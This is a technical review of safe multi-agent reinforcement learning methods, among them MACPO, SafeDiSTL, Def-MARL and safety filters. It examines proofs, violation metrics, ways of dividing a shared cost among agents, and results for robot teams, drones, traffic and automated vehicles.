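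So the method that Gu and colleagues described as softer has had the better safety record. But both later comparisons used code from the same library, SafePO, so a weakness in its version of MACPO could have affected both.

### Does MACPO's guarantee hold?

Gu and colleagues prove that if an idealised version of MACPO starts training with a joint policy that meets every budget, every later joint policy will meet them too, and the team's return will never fall. Individual episodes could still go over budget, because the guarantee limits only expected cost.

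The theorem also assumes that the algorithm has exact advantages and can check the KL divergence in every state. The neural-network version estimates advantages from samples, averages the divergence over the states it visited, and relies on linear approximations. Its agents act on partial observations, whereas the theorem assumes they see the full state. The experiments also began with unsafe policies, which the theorem does not cover.

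There is a more basic problem in the proof. It relies on a bound on agent i's cost after an update:

new cost ≤ old cost + surrogate for agent i + νᵢ × (total change in all the agents' policies),

where the change is measured in KL divergence and νᵢ is proportional to the largest cost advantage, positive or negative, of any action by agent i.

Suppose agent 2 can push a cart into a danger zone, which earns the team a reward. Agent 1 then incurs a cost of 1 at the next step, but it can't affect the cart. All of agent 1's actions have the same expected cost, so its cost advantages are all zero. Its surrogate and ν₁ are therefore zero too, and the bound implies that agent 1's cost can't rise. But that cost does rise if agent 2 pushes the cart more often, so the bound is false.

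The theorem also fails, because the idealised algorithm limits agent 2's step by dividing agent 1's unused budget by ν₁, and this limit disappears as ν₁ approaches zero. If agent 2 has no costs of its own, it can keep pushing more often until agent 1 is over budget.

Agent 1's surrogate mistakenly assumes that the other agents will behave as they did before. For reward, MACPO accounts for the agents that have already changed. It could do the same for cost, but each agent would then have to check its update against everyone's budgets. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) lists MACPO's paper among several that lack theoretical guarantees, but doesn't mention this problem.

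The mistake can matter even if all the agents incur the same cost, as in the robot benchmarks. Suppose the current cost is 3 and the budget is 5. The neural-network version of MACPO compares each agent's change with the cost at the start of the round, so two agents can each make a change that would add 2 on its own. If the effects add up, the new cost is 7. MACPO can correct this in the next round, but the team has already exceeded its budget. This may be one reason MACPO exceeds its budget in the later comparisons, although sampling errors and linear approximations could also explain it.

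### Counting the cost of learning

A warehouse robot that learns on the job can hit people before it learns to avoid them. A test at the end of training would miss these injuries if the final policy is safe, so researchers add up cost during training.

Ding and colleagues measure constraint violation over T episodes as

Violation(T) = max(0, Σₜ (cₜ − b)),

where cₜ is the expected cost of episode t and b the budget. They pair it with regret, which is roughly the reward lost during training compared with the best policies within budget. They study two opponents who share a budget but move independently, and prove that for their algorithm both measures grow no faster than the square root of T. If the violation grows at that rate, a hundred times as many episodes bring ten times the total violation, but only a tenth as much per episode.

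The formula adds up the episodes before it removes negative values, so a safe episode can cancel an unsafe one. The earlier run of Go or Wait shows this effect. If the agents play one episode between updates, they exceed the budget by 0.5 in each of the first 67 episodes and then alternate between waiting and going.

| | After 67 episodes | After 1,067 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Violation(T), with cancelling | 33.5 | 33.5 |
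| Total excess, counting only episodes over budget | 33.5 | 283.5 |
| Episodes over budget | 67 | 567 |

By the first measure, the violation stops growing after episode 67, even though the agents still exceed the budget in half of all later episodes. Letting episodes under the budget offset those over it makes sense if the budget is a permit for average noise, because quiet days make up for loud ones. But if people are standing in the aisle, the measure in the second row is better, because an empty aisle later doesn't undo an injury.

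Dividing the final multiplier, 10.05, by the step size, 0.3, also gives 33.5, because λ rises and falls with the same running total. Shmueli and Shperberg use this relationship to show that if λ grows more slowly than the number of updates, the long-run average cost will meet the limit. They point out that this result doesn't cover how many episodes exceed the limit.

Regret and violations also need to be read together. The best policy within budget in Go or Wait earns 5 per episode. The team earns 10 per episode in the first 67 episodes, so its regret is −335, which looks excellent only because the agents are breaking the rule. A team that always waits has no violations but adds 5 to its regret in every episode.

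Ding and colleagues note that no algorithm can keep both regret and constraint violation growing more slowly than the number of episodes if the constraints can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. Their own result therefore assumes that the costs vary randomly around fixed averages.

### Other methods, for larger teams and scarcer data

CMIX, which Liu and colleagues published in 2021, limits peak as well as average cost. It extends QMIX, a method that estimates the value of each agent's actions and combines the estimates into a value for the team. CMIX changes the reward to account for violations of the peak limit. It met its constraints in experiments, but *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that it has no theoretical analysis to guarantee safety.

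Other researchers have tried to reduce how much each agent needs to know. In Safe Dec-PG, by Lu and colleagues (2021), agents communicate with their neighbours until their policies agree. Gu and colleagues object that this amounts to making neighbours share parameters, which can lead to worse policies. A later approach lets each agent learn from its local neighbourhood, assuming that agents' influence on each other fades quickly with distance. But the agents still need the multipliers for the whole system, which could expose sensitive information. *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025) aims to solve this problem, among others.

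*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) breaks the team into pairs. Ten agents form 45 pairs, far fewer than the possible joint actions. All the pairs share the same networks, one estimating the reward from a pair's actions and another estimating their effect on the constraint. The agents then exchange messages to find a good joint action.

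Because the reward and constraint estimates are separate, the user can change λ after training to get different trade-offs between reward and safety from the same model. Suppose one action has an estimated reward of 10 and a constraint score of −5, and another has 9 and −1. The agents prefer the second if λ is above 0.25.

In navigation tasks with 3 to 10 agents, these compromises were better than those of MAPPO-Lagrangian and four other methods. But the researchers trained a separate model of each competing method for every fixed weighting of reward and safety, so the comparison doesn't test which method best meets a given budget. The method's guarantees assume that no agent's actions affect where another agent moves, which is true in the navigation tasks but not in Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, where the agents share a body. The researchers also assume that strong duality holds when agents choose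 independently, but Go or Wait is a counterexample.

Shmueli and Shperberg try to reduce the real experience that training needs. Their method, CA-MAMBA, learns a simulator of the environment that also predicts cost, and trains the agents mostly on simulated episodes. It sets the multiplier from the cost of real episodes because the simulator tends to underestimate cost. In 17 of the 18 runs they checked, the simulator predicted less cost than the agents actually incurred, and in the runs with a learned multiplier its predictions were about a third too low.

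After 100,000 steps in StarCraft, CA-MAMBA had a lower cost than both older algorithms in 23 of 24 combinations of map and cost limit. To match its cost and win rate, MAPPO-Lagrangian typically needed 10 to 20 times as many steps. CA-MAMBA still missed the zero-casualty limit on every map. On one map, the researchers compared its learned multiplier with fixed prices:

| Price on cost | Average cost | Battles won |
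|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| Learned (0.54 by the end) | 2.05 | 95% |
| 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| 5 | 8.00 | 0% |

A fixed penalty weight of 1 did slightly better than the learned weight, which rose too slowly. At a weight of 5, the agents learned to avoid combat. They then incurred the maximum cost, because the environment also adds cost for surviving units when enemies remain at the end.

CA-MAMBA needed fewer training steps, but it did not cause less harm during training. On 2×4 Ant with a limit of 25, its average cost was 83 at 800,000 steps and 17 at 1 million. Over that first million steps, it accumulated more cost above the limit than MACPO, though MACPO's robot had earned only about a seventh as much reward.

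## Three robots and one payload: dividing a shared violation among agents

MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian give every agent its own cost and budget, but some rules are hard to divide among agents. Suppose three robots push one heavy package through a warehouse and the package hits a post. The team has broken a rule, but none of the robots has hit anything. A simulator can record how far the package overlapped the post, but that number doesn't show which robot should have pushed differently.

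Kushwaha and colleagues suggest penalizing each agent for the extra risk it adds to the team's total. They also say it is hard to design local costs that provably agree with the team's overall safety. *SafeDiSTL*, by Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, attempts something similar. It estimates how strongly each robot's action affected the violation and penalizes the robots in proportion.

### Why equal charges can leave a team stuck

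The simplest approach penalises every agent for the team's full violation. Suppose the package is heading for the post, and the team could get around it if one robot pushed sideways while the other two kept pushing towards the goal. If the package hits the post, all three robots are penalised, including the two whose pushing was useful. If all three respond by pushing less, the package stops short of the post, and the team avoids the penalty but fails to make the delivery. Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*, describe a similar deadlock between two delivery robots at a narrow corridor. When the robots share the collision penalty equally, both wait and neither goes through.

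Equal charging is correct on average. If a robot's action makes no difference to the violation, the cost that follows it is sometimes high and sometimes low for unrelated reasons, and these differences cancel out over enough episodes. But each robot's training signal also includes the effects of the other robots' actions, so this may take more episodes than the researcher can run. In the meantime, the robots may have learned to stand still, and a robot that starts pushing alone may gain nothing.

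Dividing the cost unequally also has a drawback. A team with one shared reward and one budget has a single Lagrange multiplier λ, so every agent should face the same penalty rate for adding to the violation. In a team of three, a robot assigned 60% of the cost acts as if the multiplier were 1.8λ, and one assigned 10% acts as if it were 0.3λ. The first may give up too much reward to avoid a violation, and the second may give up too little. *SafeDiSTL* acknowledges in an appendix that preserving the total cost does not make the resulting gradient an unbiased estimate of the original one. The case for unequal shares is therefore that they help a team learn from a limited number of episodes, a claim that needs to be tested experimentally.

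### How SafeDiSTL divides the cost

The method starts from a rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. For the package, the rule is "always keep clear of the obstacles". Each episode's score, called its robustness, is the smallest margin by which the team kept the rule at any step. A positive score means the team kept the rule throughout. A score of −3 means the worst violation was 3, which becomes the episode's cost.

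A learning algorithm needs to know when that cost arose. SafeDiSTL uses a running-maximum cost, which Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, developed for single agents. They wanted a limit that applies at every step, but a separate constraint for each step makes the problem intractable. They limited the expected maximum over the episode instead. If vₜ is the violation at step t, the running maximum and the cost charged at that step are

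mₜ = max(mₜ₋₁, vₜ) and Δₜ = mₜ − mₜ₋₁,

with m starting at 0. Violations of 0, 2, 1 and 3 give running maxima of 0, 2, 2 and 3, and so increments of 0, 2, 0 and 1. The increments add up to 3, the worst violation, whereas the violations themselves add up to 6. An algorithm designed to control a sum can therefore control a maximum, as long as it doesn't discount later steps. Its cost critic also needs the running maximum as an input, because a violation of 2 costs nothing if the team has already reached 3.

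The measure therefore does not account for duration. Once the package has overlapped a post by 3, the team can repeat the same collision for the rest of the episode without increasing the measured violation. This may be acceptable if the first hard impact does all the damage, but it is a poor measure of exposure to noise or fumes. Like any expected-cost constraint, a budget on the expected maximum only loosely limits the violation in a single episode.

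The next step is to measure influence. SafeDiSTL needs a differentiable simulator, in which software can calculate how a small change in any action would alter everything that happens afterwards. It works back from the episode's score to the action aᵢ,ₜ that robot i took at step t, and computes

zᵢ,ₜ = ‖∂(−ρ̃)/∂aᵢ,ₜ‖,

the size of the effect that a small change in that action would have on the violation. Here ρ̃ is a smoothed version of the score. The exact score depends only on the single worst moment, so its derivative could miss a robot's influence on moments that were nearly as bad. Dividing each robot's sensitivity by the sum for all the robots at that step gives weights wᵢ,ₜ that add up to 1, and robot i's cost is

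c̃ᵢ,ₜ = N Δₜ wᵢ,ₜ,

where N is the number of agents. If all the sensitivities are zero, the weights are equal.

The table applies this to the four violations above, with invented weights for three robots.

| Step | Violation | Increment | Weights | Costs of robots 1, 2 and 3 | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | not needed | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 3.6, 1.8, 0.6 | 2 |
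| 3 | 1 | 0 | not needed | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6, 1.8 | 1 |
| Whole episode | worst: 3 | 3 | | 4.2, 2.4, 2.4 | 3 |

The factor N keeps the mean cost equal to the increment at every step. The robots then weigh reward against cost much as in MAPPO-Lagrangian, but they share one multiplier. This multiplier depends on the undivided cost of the whole episode, so no way of dividing the cost can make a team appear to be within budget. Limits that apply to a single robot, such as its distance from a wall, keep separate costs and multipliers.

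One weakness is that the weights at each step reflect only the robots' influence at that step, while the simulated package, which has fifty times the mass of a robot, keeps drifting after a push. If robot 1 starts it drifting towards a post and robot 2 has the most influence when it arrives, the weights assign most of the violation to robot 2. The critic then links that share to robot 2's earlier decisions rather than to robot 1's push, because each robot's critic predicts only that robot's own share.

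The method also needs gradients, which limits where it can work. Physical contact is abrupt, and the researchers used a simulator that smooths it. Without gradients, one could change each action slightly and rerun the simulation. For three robots with two-part actions over 500 steps, that could mean 3,000 extra runs per episode, although only the steps where the cost rises need weights.

### Counting success and safety in the same episode

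In the transport experiment, three robots push a package around one, two or three round obstacles to a goal, and the package has to stay at least 2 centimetres clear of every obstacle. The researchers trained each method with six random seeds, for 15 million simulation steps each. They tested every trained team on the same 500 starting positions for each number of obstacles. These are the averages with one obstacle:

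| Method | Return | Reached the goal | Kept the rule | Did both (safe success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 133.7 | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MACPO | 49.3 | 0.0% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 105.5 | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| SafeDiSTL | 125.8 | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

MAPPO, which ignores the rule, has the highest return and reaches the goal most often, but only about one in nine of its deliveries is safe.

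The last column is necessary because the separate rates of success and safety don't determine how often a team delivers safely. With MAPPO-Lagrangian, the team reached the goal in 33.9% of episodes and kept the rule in 33.4%, but did both in only 7.0%. About four in five of the deliveries therefore broke the rule, and most of the episodes without a violation ended without a delivery. In general, if a share p of episodes succeed and a share q are safe, the share that are both can lie anywhere between max(0, p + q − 1) and the smaller of p and q, which here means between 0 and 33.4%. If success and safety were unrelated, it would be 11.3%. With SafeDiSTL, about five in six deliveries were safe.

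SafeDiSTL's safe success rate falls to 16.2% with two obstacles and 3.5% with three, compared with 4.5% and 2.2% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. The lead of 1.3 percentage points with three obstacles is weak evidence of an advantage, because SafeDiSTL's rate has a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL also kept the rule in fewer episodes than MAPPO-Lagrangian did (17.4% against 21.2%). The abstract of *SafeDiSTL* reports 1.6 to 5.1 times the safe success rate of constrained baselines. The upper figure compares 35.6% with MAPPO-Lagrangian's 7.0%, but plain MAPPO did slightly better than MAPPO-Lagrangian, and SafeDiSTL's rate is about four times plain MAPPO's.

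In the navigation experiment, four agents pass through gaps in two barriers and must stay in radio contact, relaying messages through one another if necessary. No link the network needs may ever exceed 3.325 metres. The team succeeds if all four agents are at the destination for the last 20 of 250 steps. The researchers again used six seeds and tested each trained team for 128 episodes.

| Method | Return | Reached the goal | Stayed connected | Did both |
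|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 130.4 | 51.2% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| MACPO | 90.3 | 11.9% | 31.3% | 4.4% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 114.1 | 53.0% | 56.6% | 32.8% |
| SafeDiSTL | 125.1 | 71.9% | 54.7% | 43.9% |

SafeDiSTL leads MAPPO-Lagrangian by 11.1 percentage points, or about a third. MAPPO-Lagrangian would rank first on connectivity alone, and MAPPO would rank first on return, even though MAPPO reached the destination less often than SafeDiSTL. The reward includes progress towards the goal, so a team can earn a high return without getting every robot there. Even the best method lost its connection in 45% of the tests.

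The traffic experiment has no clear point of success. Six agents control how many vehicles leave six outer districts for a shared city centre, which becomes congested above about 8,786 vehicles. After training with six seeds and testing on 1,000 episodes each, SafeDiSTL completed 71% as many trips as MAPPO and spent 0.3% as much time above the limit. MACPO never exceeded the limit but completed only 48% as many trips, and MAPPO-Lagrangian completed 43%. Part of the delay moved to the outer districts, where vehicles waited to enter the centre. Total time in the network was 3% higher under SafeDiSTL than under MAPPO, although fewer vehicles reached their destinations.

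### How much of the gain comes from the division?

All the baseline results come from the SafeDiSTL paper's own runs, and its versions of MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian differ from SafeDiSTL in more than how they divide the cost. Both baselines compute the cost from the violation at each step instead of its running maximum. They also train a separate neural network for each agent, whereas SafeDiSTL trains one network on the experience of the whole team. MACPO's transport result looks more like failed training than caution, because the team never delivered the package and still broke the rule in 91% of episodes.

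A better test is to keep SafeDiSTL's shared network and charge every agent equally. The researchers tried four versions, combining either the running maximum or the cost at each step with either a fixed step size for the multiplier or Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size. Traffic figures are relative to MAPPO.

| Version | Transport, one obstacle: safe success | Navigation: safe success | Traffic: trips | Traffic: time above limit |
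|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, running maximum | 0.2% | 2.6% | 79% | 0.5% |
| Equal, running maximum, Adam | 5.6% | 0.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Equal, cost at each step | 0.0% | 12.0% | 39% | 0.004% |
| Equal, cost at each step, Adam | 0.0% | 10.2% | 88% | 98.5% |
| SafeDiSTL | 35.6% | 43.9% | 71% | 0.3% |

The transport results are good evidence that penalizing agents equally for a shared violation can leave a team stuck. All four versions kept the package clear of the obstacle in 58% to 75% of episodes, but none delivered it in more than 8.4%. In navigation, the team stayed connected in 90% of episodes under one version but reached the destination in only 13%.

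Equal charges worked better in traffic. With equal charges, the running maximum and a fixed step size, the team completed more trips than SafeDiSTL and spent almost as little time above the limit. SafeDiSTL's lead over MACPO in that task therefore can't be evidence for unequal charges. Equal charges plausibly worked better because all six agents send vehicles into the same centre in much the same way, so there is little difference in their influence to detect. The table also shows that results depend heavily on the multiplier's step size. After a switch to Adam, the best equal-charge traffic controller did almost nothing to enforce the limit.

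### Influence, avoidable risk and the cost of giving way

SafeDiSTL measures the size of a robot's influence but not its direction. If one robot pushes the package towards a post and another pushes equally hard to keep it away, both may receive the same weight. The weight only determines how strongly the cost affects a robot's learning, so over many episodes the second robot can still learn that the cost is lower when it pushes away from the post. Until then, the method may discourage the action that the team needs.

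*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) instead holds agents responsible for avoidable risk. It studies automated cars merging onto a motorway among human drivers. A learned model generates eight possible futures for each action a car might take, and the action's risk is the average cost of the worst two. The car is responsible only for the amount by which the risk of its action exceeds the expected risk under a reference policy, which resembles its current policy but favours low-risk actions. If accelerating into a gap has a predicted risk of 5 and the reference policy has an expected risk of 2, the car is responsible for 3. If it brakes, with a risk of 1, it is responsible for nothing, however much braking affects the other cars.

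Cars with more responsibility then have to reduce their risk by more. When Teng and colleagues gave every car the same responsibility, success in dense traffic fell from 31% to 13% and average speed from 22.0 to 13.9 metres per second. They count an episode as a success only if nobody crashes and every car on the ramp merges, so their success rate is also a safe success rate. Crashes rose only from 4.7% to 6.7%, which is within the variation between their three test seeds. Equal responsibility mainly slowed traffic, much as it made the package robots stop. In medium traffic, success barely changed, although average speed still dropped by about a quarter. Teng and colleagues cite SafeDiSTL but don't test against it, so it isn't known which of the two ways of assigning responsibility works better.

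Both methods vary one agent's action while holding the others' current actions fixed, so they can miss a violation that several agents cause together. If both agents go in Go or Wait, neither could have prevented the cost by waiting alone, so comparing one agent at a time assigns responsibility to neither. *Who is Responsible?* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead considers every possible group of agents switching to a safe policy, and divides the benefit using the Shapley value. Each agent's share is the benefit it adds when it joins the group, averaged over every possible joining order. In Go or Wait, the first agent to switch prevents nothing and the second prevents the whole cost, so on average each is responsible for half. The drawback is that the number of groups grows exponentially, from 8 for three agents to over a million for twenty.

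None of these measures accounts for how much an agent loses by giving way. In Cao and colleagues' corridor example, either robot can prevent the collision, but one is carrying an urgent package and the other is empty. Their method, LiRA, keeps a single multiplier for the shared cost and learns what share of the penalty each agent should bear. It runs copies of the training process a few updates ahead, estimates which shares would increase the agents' total reward, then discards the copies. Unlike the package robots, LiRA's agents have separate rewards, so changing the shares can move them to a different equilibrium with the same shared cost.

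In one test, three buildings controlled their cooling under a shared limit on electricity use. LiRA improved total comfort from −16,870 to −14,510, where higher is better, compared with equal shares of the penalty. Average use above the cap was almost unchanged, at 28.7 kilowatt-hours against a budget of 28.8. In the episode the researchers examined, the gain came mostly from a building that had been too cold. Cooling it less both saved electricity and improved comfort, so a fully trained agent would have done so whatever its share of the penalty. The larger share seems to have corrected unfinished learning, so the test provides little evidence about agents whose interests conflict.

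The result is also sensitive to the method's settings. Cao and colleagues tried six other settings, with three seeds each. Three of the six produced less comfort than equal shares did, and all six exceeded the electricity budget on average. LiRA's shares also stay the same in every state. If the urgent package passes from one robot to the other, the robot that has learned to wait at the corridor will still bear the larger share of the penalty.

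## Drone teams held to zero violations

The methods described so far limit the average cost over episodes, however a team divides the penalty for a violation, and an average can hide how the harm is spread. Suppose two drone teams each fly 100 episodes with an average cost of 1. Team A has a cost of 100 in one episode and 0 in the rest, while Team B has a cost of 1 in every episode.

| | Team A | Team B |
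|---|---|---|
| Mean cost per episode | 1 | 1 |
| Violation rate | 1% | 100% |
| Worst cost in an episode | 100 | 1 |

Both teams meet an expected-cost budget of 1. If the cost counts scratched parcels, accepting both seems fair, since each team scratches 100. But if a cost of 1 means a near miss and a cost of 100 means a crash into a crowd, team B is much safer, even though its violation rate is a hundred times higher. Both teams violate a state-wise constraint, because it has to hold at every moment of every episode.

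In *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) argue that real-world robots always need zero violations. Their algorithm, Def-MARL, trains teams with that target.

### Why a budget of zero is hard to learn

If costs can't be negative, no team can be under a budget of zero, so giving MAPPO-Lagrangian that budget means its multiplier λ can only rise. That makes a zero budget a problematic, if seemingly easier, way to prevent violations, even though an expected cost of zero means that they almost never happen.

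In Go or Wait this does no harm. With a budget of 0 and a step size of 0.3, λ reaches 10.2 after 34 updates and stays there, because two agents that wait incur no cost. A neural network that still tries random actions will occasionally cause a collision, and each collision permanently raises λ. Since λ multiplies the cost, the updates to the network grow as λ grows, and training becomes unstable. Zhang and colleagues tried three learning rates for λ in one of their tasks. The slowest produced an unsafe policy, and the other two made training unstable and greatly increased the task cost.

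### The epigraph form

Def-MARL gives each agent a constraint value that is positive when the agent is unsafe, such as the required distance from an obstacle minus the actual distance. The team also has a task cost J, which is the negative of its reward and does not measure safety. Let H(π) be the highest constraint value that any agent will reach from now on under the joint policy π. The team should minimise J(π) while keeping H(π) at or below 0.

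The epigraph form of this problem adds a variable z, an upper bound on the task cost:

minimise z subject to min over π of [ max{ H(π), J(π) − z } ] ≤ 0.

For a given z, the policy minimises the larger of the worst future constraint value and the task cost minus z. If this minimum is 0 or less, some policy is safe and has a task cost of at most z. The remaining problem is to find the smallest such z.

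Suppose two drones have to get through a corridor with a post in it. The table gives four plans with invented figures.

| Plan | Worst value, drone 1 | Worst value, drone 2 | Task cost | Score at z = 1 | z = 2 | z = 3 | z = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly side by side; drone 2 clips the post | −0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drone 2 moves over; drone 1 scrapes the wall | 0.3 | −0.1 | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
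| Fly in single file | −0.1 | −0.1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Stay outside | −0.5 | −0.5 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | −0.5 |

At z = 1 and z = 2 the lowest score is positive, so no safe plan keeps the task cost within z. At z = 3, flying in single file scores 0 and is the safe plan with the lowest task cost. At z = 10 the drones stay outside, because with such a large z the policy can only improve its safety margin. A large z doesn't inflate the updates, because z is subtracted from the task cost, whereas λ multiplies the safety cost.

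Def-MARL trains its policies much as MAPPO does, but each policy takes z as an extra input. Every training episode starts with a random z, so a single network learns how to act for each value. After each step, z falls by the team's task cost for that step. If z is 3 and the step's task cost is 0.2, the team has 2.8 left for the rest of the episode.

### Choosing z without a central planner

In flight, no drone can compute the whole team's task cost, so each one predicts its own worst future constraint value from its own observations and its neighbours' messages. It looks for the smallest z at which that prediction is 0 or less. The drones then compare these values and all use the largest. Zhang and colleagues present a theorem that this gives the same z as a central planner would choose, provided no two values of z lead to the same task cost.

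The corridor table is a counterexample. Suppose z can only take the four values shown, each of which leads to a different task cost. Drone 1 picks z = 1, because only drone 2 would hit the post. Drone 2 picks z = 2, the first value at which it predicts it will be safe. The team uses the larger value, 2, and so chooses the plan in which drone 1 scrapes the wall. The proof correctly shows that raising z can't increase the worst violation in the team, but then assumes the same for each drone separately.

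The drones could avoid this mistake by raising z until all of them accept the same value. They also choose z again at every step, so drone 1 might notice the wall in time. The theorem matters little for the experiments, because Zhang and colleagues normally let each agent use its own z without comparing it with the others'. In six simulated tasks, comparing values changed the share of safe agents by at most about one percentage point, and sometimes lowered it.

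### Simulated teams and real drones

In those six tasks, three agents work toward aims such as covering a set of goals while steering around obstacles and one another. Two further tasks use the HalfCheetah from Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo. Zhang and colleagues compared Def-MARL with fixed penalties of three sizes and with three versions of MAPPO-Lagrangian. They trained each method with three random seeds and tested it from 32 starting positions.

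The safety rate is the share of agents that stay safe for a whole episode. Def-MARL's was between 97.9% and 99.0% in the six tasks. Teams trained with small penalties for violations had low task costs but frequent violations, while teams trained with large penalties were about as safe as Def-MARL but had much higher task costs. In a corridor task with three goals, Def-MARL's agents covered all three, while small penalties led the team to leave one agent behind and the largest penalties led it to ignore the goals.

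The comparison with MAPPO-Lagrangian is weaker than it looks. In two of the three versions, the multiplier λ changed so slowly that it was almost a fixed penalty. The third version, in which λ changed faster, did worst of all in the six tasks.

Violations also look rarer when counted per agent than per episode. If 2.1% of agents break a rule in teams of three, between 2.1% and 6.3% of episodes contain a violation, depending on how often agents break rules together. Zhang and colleagues also trained a policy with 8 agents and tested it with 512. In that test, 99.5% of agents stayed safe, which still leaves an average of between two and three unsafe agents per episode. When the agents compared their values of z, the safety rate rose to 99.9%, or about one unsafe agent in every two episodes.

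Greater safety somewhat reduced task performance. Def-MARL can require the predicted constraint value to stay below 0 by a buffer, to allow for prediction errors. In a task where agents spread out along a line, 93.4% of agents stayed safe without a buffer, and the task cost was 0.102. With the largest buffer, all agents stayed safe, and the task cost was about a quarter higher, at 0.127.

Zhang and colleagues then flew the policies on Crazyflies, which are small quadcopters. A laptop ran the policies and gave each one only the information its drone would have had. The researchers compared the policies with model predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead using a model of how the drones move. In one task, three drones had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover a set of goals. In the other, two drones had to keep a moving target in sight without getting too close to it. The researchers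 ran each method from 16 starting positions per task.

| Method | Corridor: safe and all goals covered | Inspection: runs without a violation | Inspection: time steps with the target out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Def-MARL | 100% | 100% | 85.5 |
| Central planner | 0% | 100% | 206 |
| Separate planners | 62.5% | 43.75% | 251 |

The central planner tended to send only the nearest drone towards the goals. Its success rate rose to 87.5% when the researchers told it which drone should go where. The separate planners had these assignments from the start. A violation means entering a safety zone wider than the drone, so the drones didn't necessarily touch. Def-MARL also succeeded in all nine runs with seven drones.

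These flights are good evidence that Def-MARL's drones can cooperate outside a simulator, but 16 runs are too few to establish a violation rate near zero. If the real drones broke a rule as often as the simulated ones in the corridor task, they would have had a 35% to 71% chance of completing all 16 without a violation. The researchers flew no other learned policies, so the flights also don't show that the epigraph form is safer than a multiplier. Def-MARL's theoretical guarantee requires an optimal policy and exact predictions, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't hold for trained networks. It also doesn't account for noise, disturbances such as wind, or communication delays.

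### States with no safe way out

A drone flying at 4 metres per second towards a wall 1 metre away has not broken any rule yet. But if it can't turn, and can brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, it needs 2 metres to stop, so no policy can prevent the crash. From 1 metre away, it can stop in time only if it is flying at about 2.8 metres per second or less.

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) calls this the feasibility issue. It argues that a team should pursue reward only inside a controlled invariant set, meaning states in which some joint policy can keep the team safe indefinitely. Training on reward in other states makes little sense. It can also distort training under a Lagrangian method with a budget of zero, because λ keeps rising after violations that no policy could have prevented.

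The agents don't know this set in advance, so they have to learn it. Each agent has a safety policy, optimized only to prevent violations, and a task policy, optimized for reward. The task policy may choose an action only if the safety policies could still keep the team safe afterwards. In states where the safety policies can't keep the team safe, the task policy copies the safety policy.

The agents take turns updating both policies. Ten agents with five actions each have almost 10 million joint actions, but taking turns requires comparing only 50 actions per state. Li and Azizan prove that the process converges to a generalised Nash equilibrium, in which no agent acting alone can improve the result without breaking the shared constraint.

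As in Go or Wait, agents that change their plans one at a time can miss an improvement that requires two of them to change together. If two drones carrying a beam can avoid a post only by both turning left, the method may wrongly treat the state as hopeless. It then confines the team to a smaller area than necessary, which makes the team too cautious rather than too bold.

The proof covers finite sets of states and actions, deterministic motion and exact calculations. The practical version, MADAC, uses neural networks and can't check every action in a continuous range, so Li and Azizan add a Lagrange multiplier. They report higher rewards and fewer violations than earlier methods, but the proof doesn't extend to the networks. The safety value discounts future margins, which shrinks distant ones towards zero, so the exact value of every safe state is 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, a violation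 of size 1 fifty steps ahead lowers the value only to about −0.005, so a small error can make a state look safe when a violation is unavoidable.

### Filters between the policy and the motors

Another approach lets the policy propose any action, and a safety filter, also called a shield, checks it before the motors respond. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, distinguish filters that offer the policy only verified actions, filters that replace an unsafe action with a verified one, and filters that change an action to the nearest safe one.

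Many filters that look for the nearest safe action use a control barrier function. This is a safety margin h that is negative in unsafe states, together with a limit on how fast it may shrink. A simple version requires

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) h(current state),

with α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.2 and the margin is 10 metres, it must be at least 8 metres after the next step and at least 6.4 after the one after that. It can approach zero but never cross it.

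This works only if some available action always meets the condition. Suppose the drone 1 metre from the wall uses its distance as the margin and chooses an action every 0.1 seconds. The condition requires at least 0.8 metres after the next step, but even the hardest braking leaves only about 0.62, so no action is acceptable. Xu and colleagues say that many filters for automated vehicles share this weakness, because they check only one step ahead and assume that an acceptable action exists.

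Their own filter predicts how every vehicle would brake to a stop along its route, and uses the smallest clearance between vehicles as the margin. An action passes only if all the vehicles could still stop safely after it. Safe braking therefore remains available at the next step, so the filter never runs out of safe actions. At each step, every vehicle needs one broadcast of the others' positions, speeds and routes, and then computes its own controls.

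Xu and colleagues prove that the vehicles stay safe if they move exactly as a standard car model predicts, start in a state where they can still avoid a collision, and exchange information without delays or losses. In simulations of a real roundabout and a real intersection, the filter prevented every collision. The filtered policies also had no collisions and a 14% shorter median travel time in a comparison with recordings of 1,264 human-driven vehicles at a roundabout.

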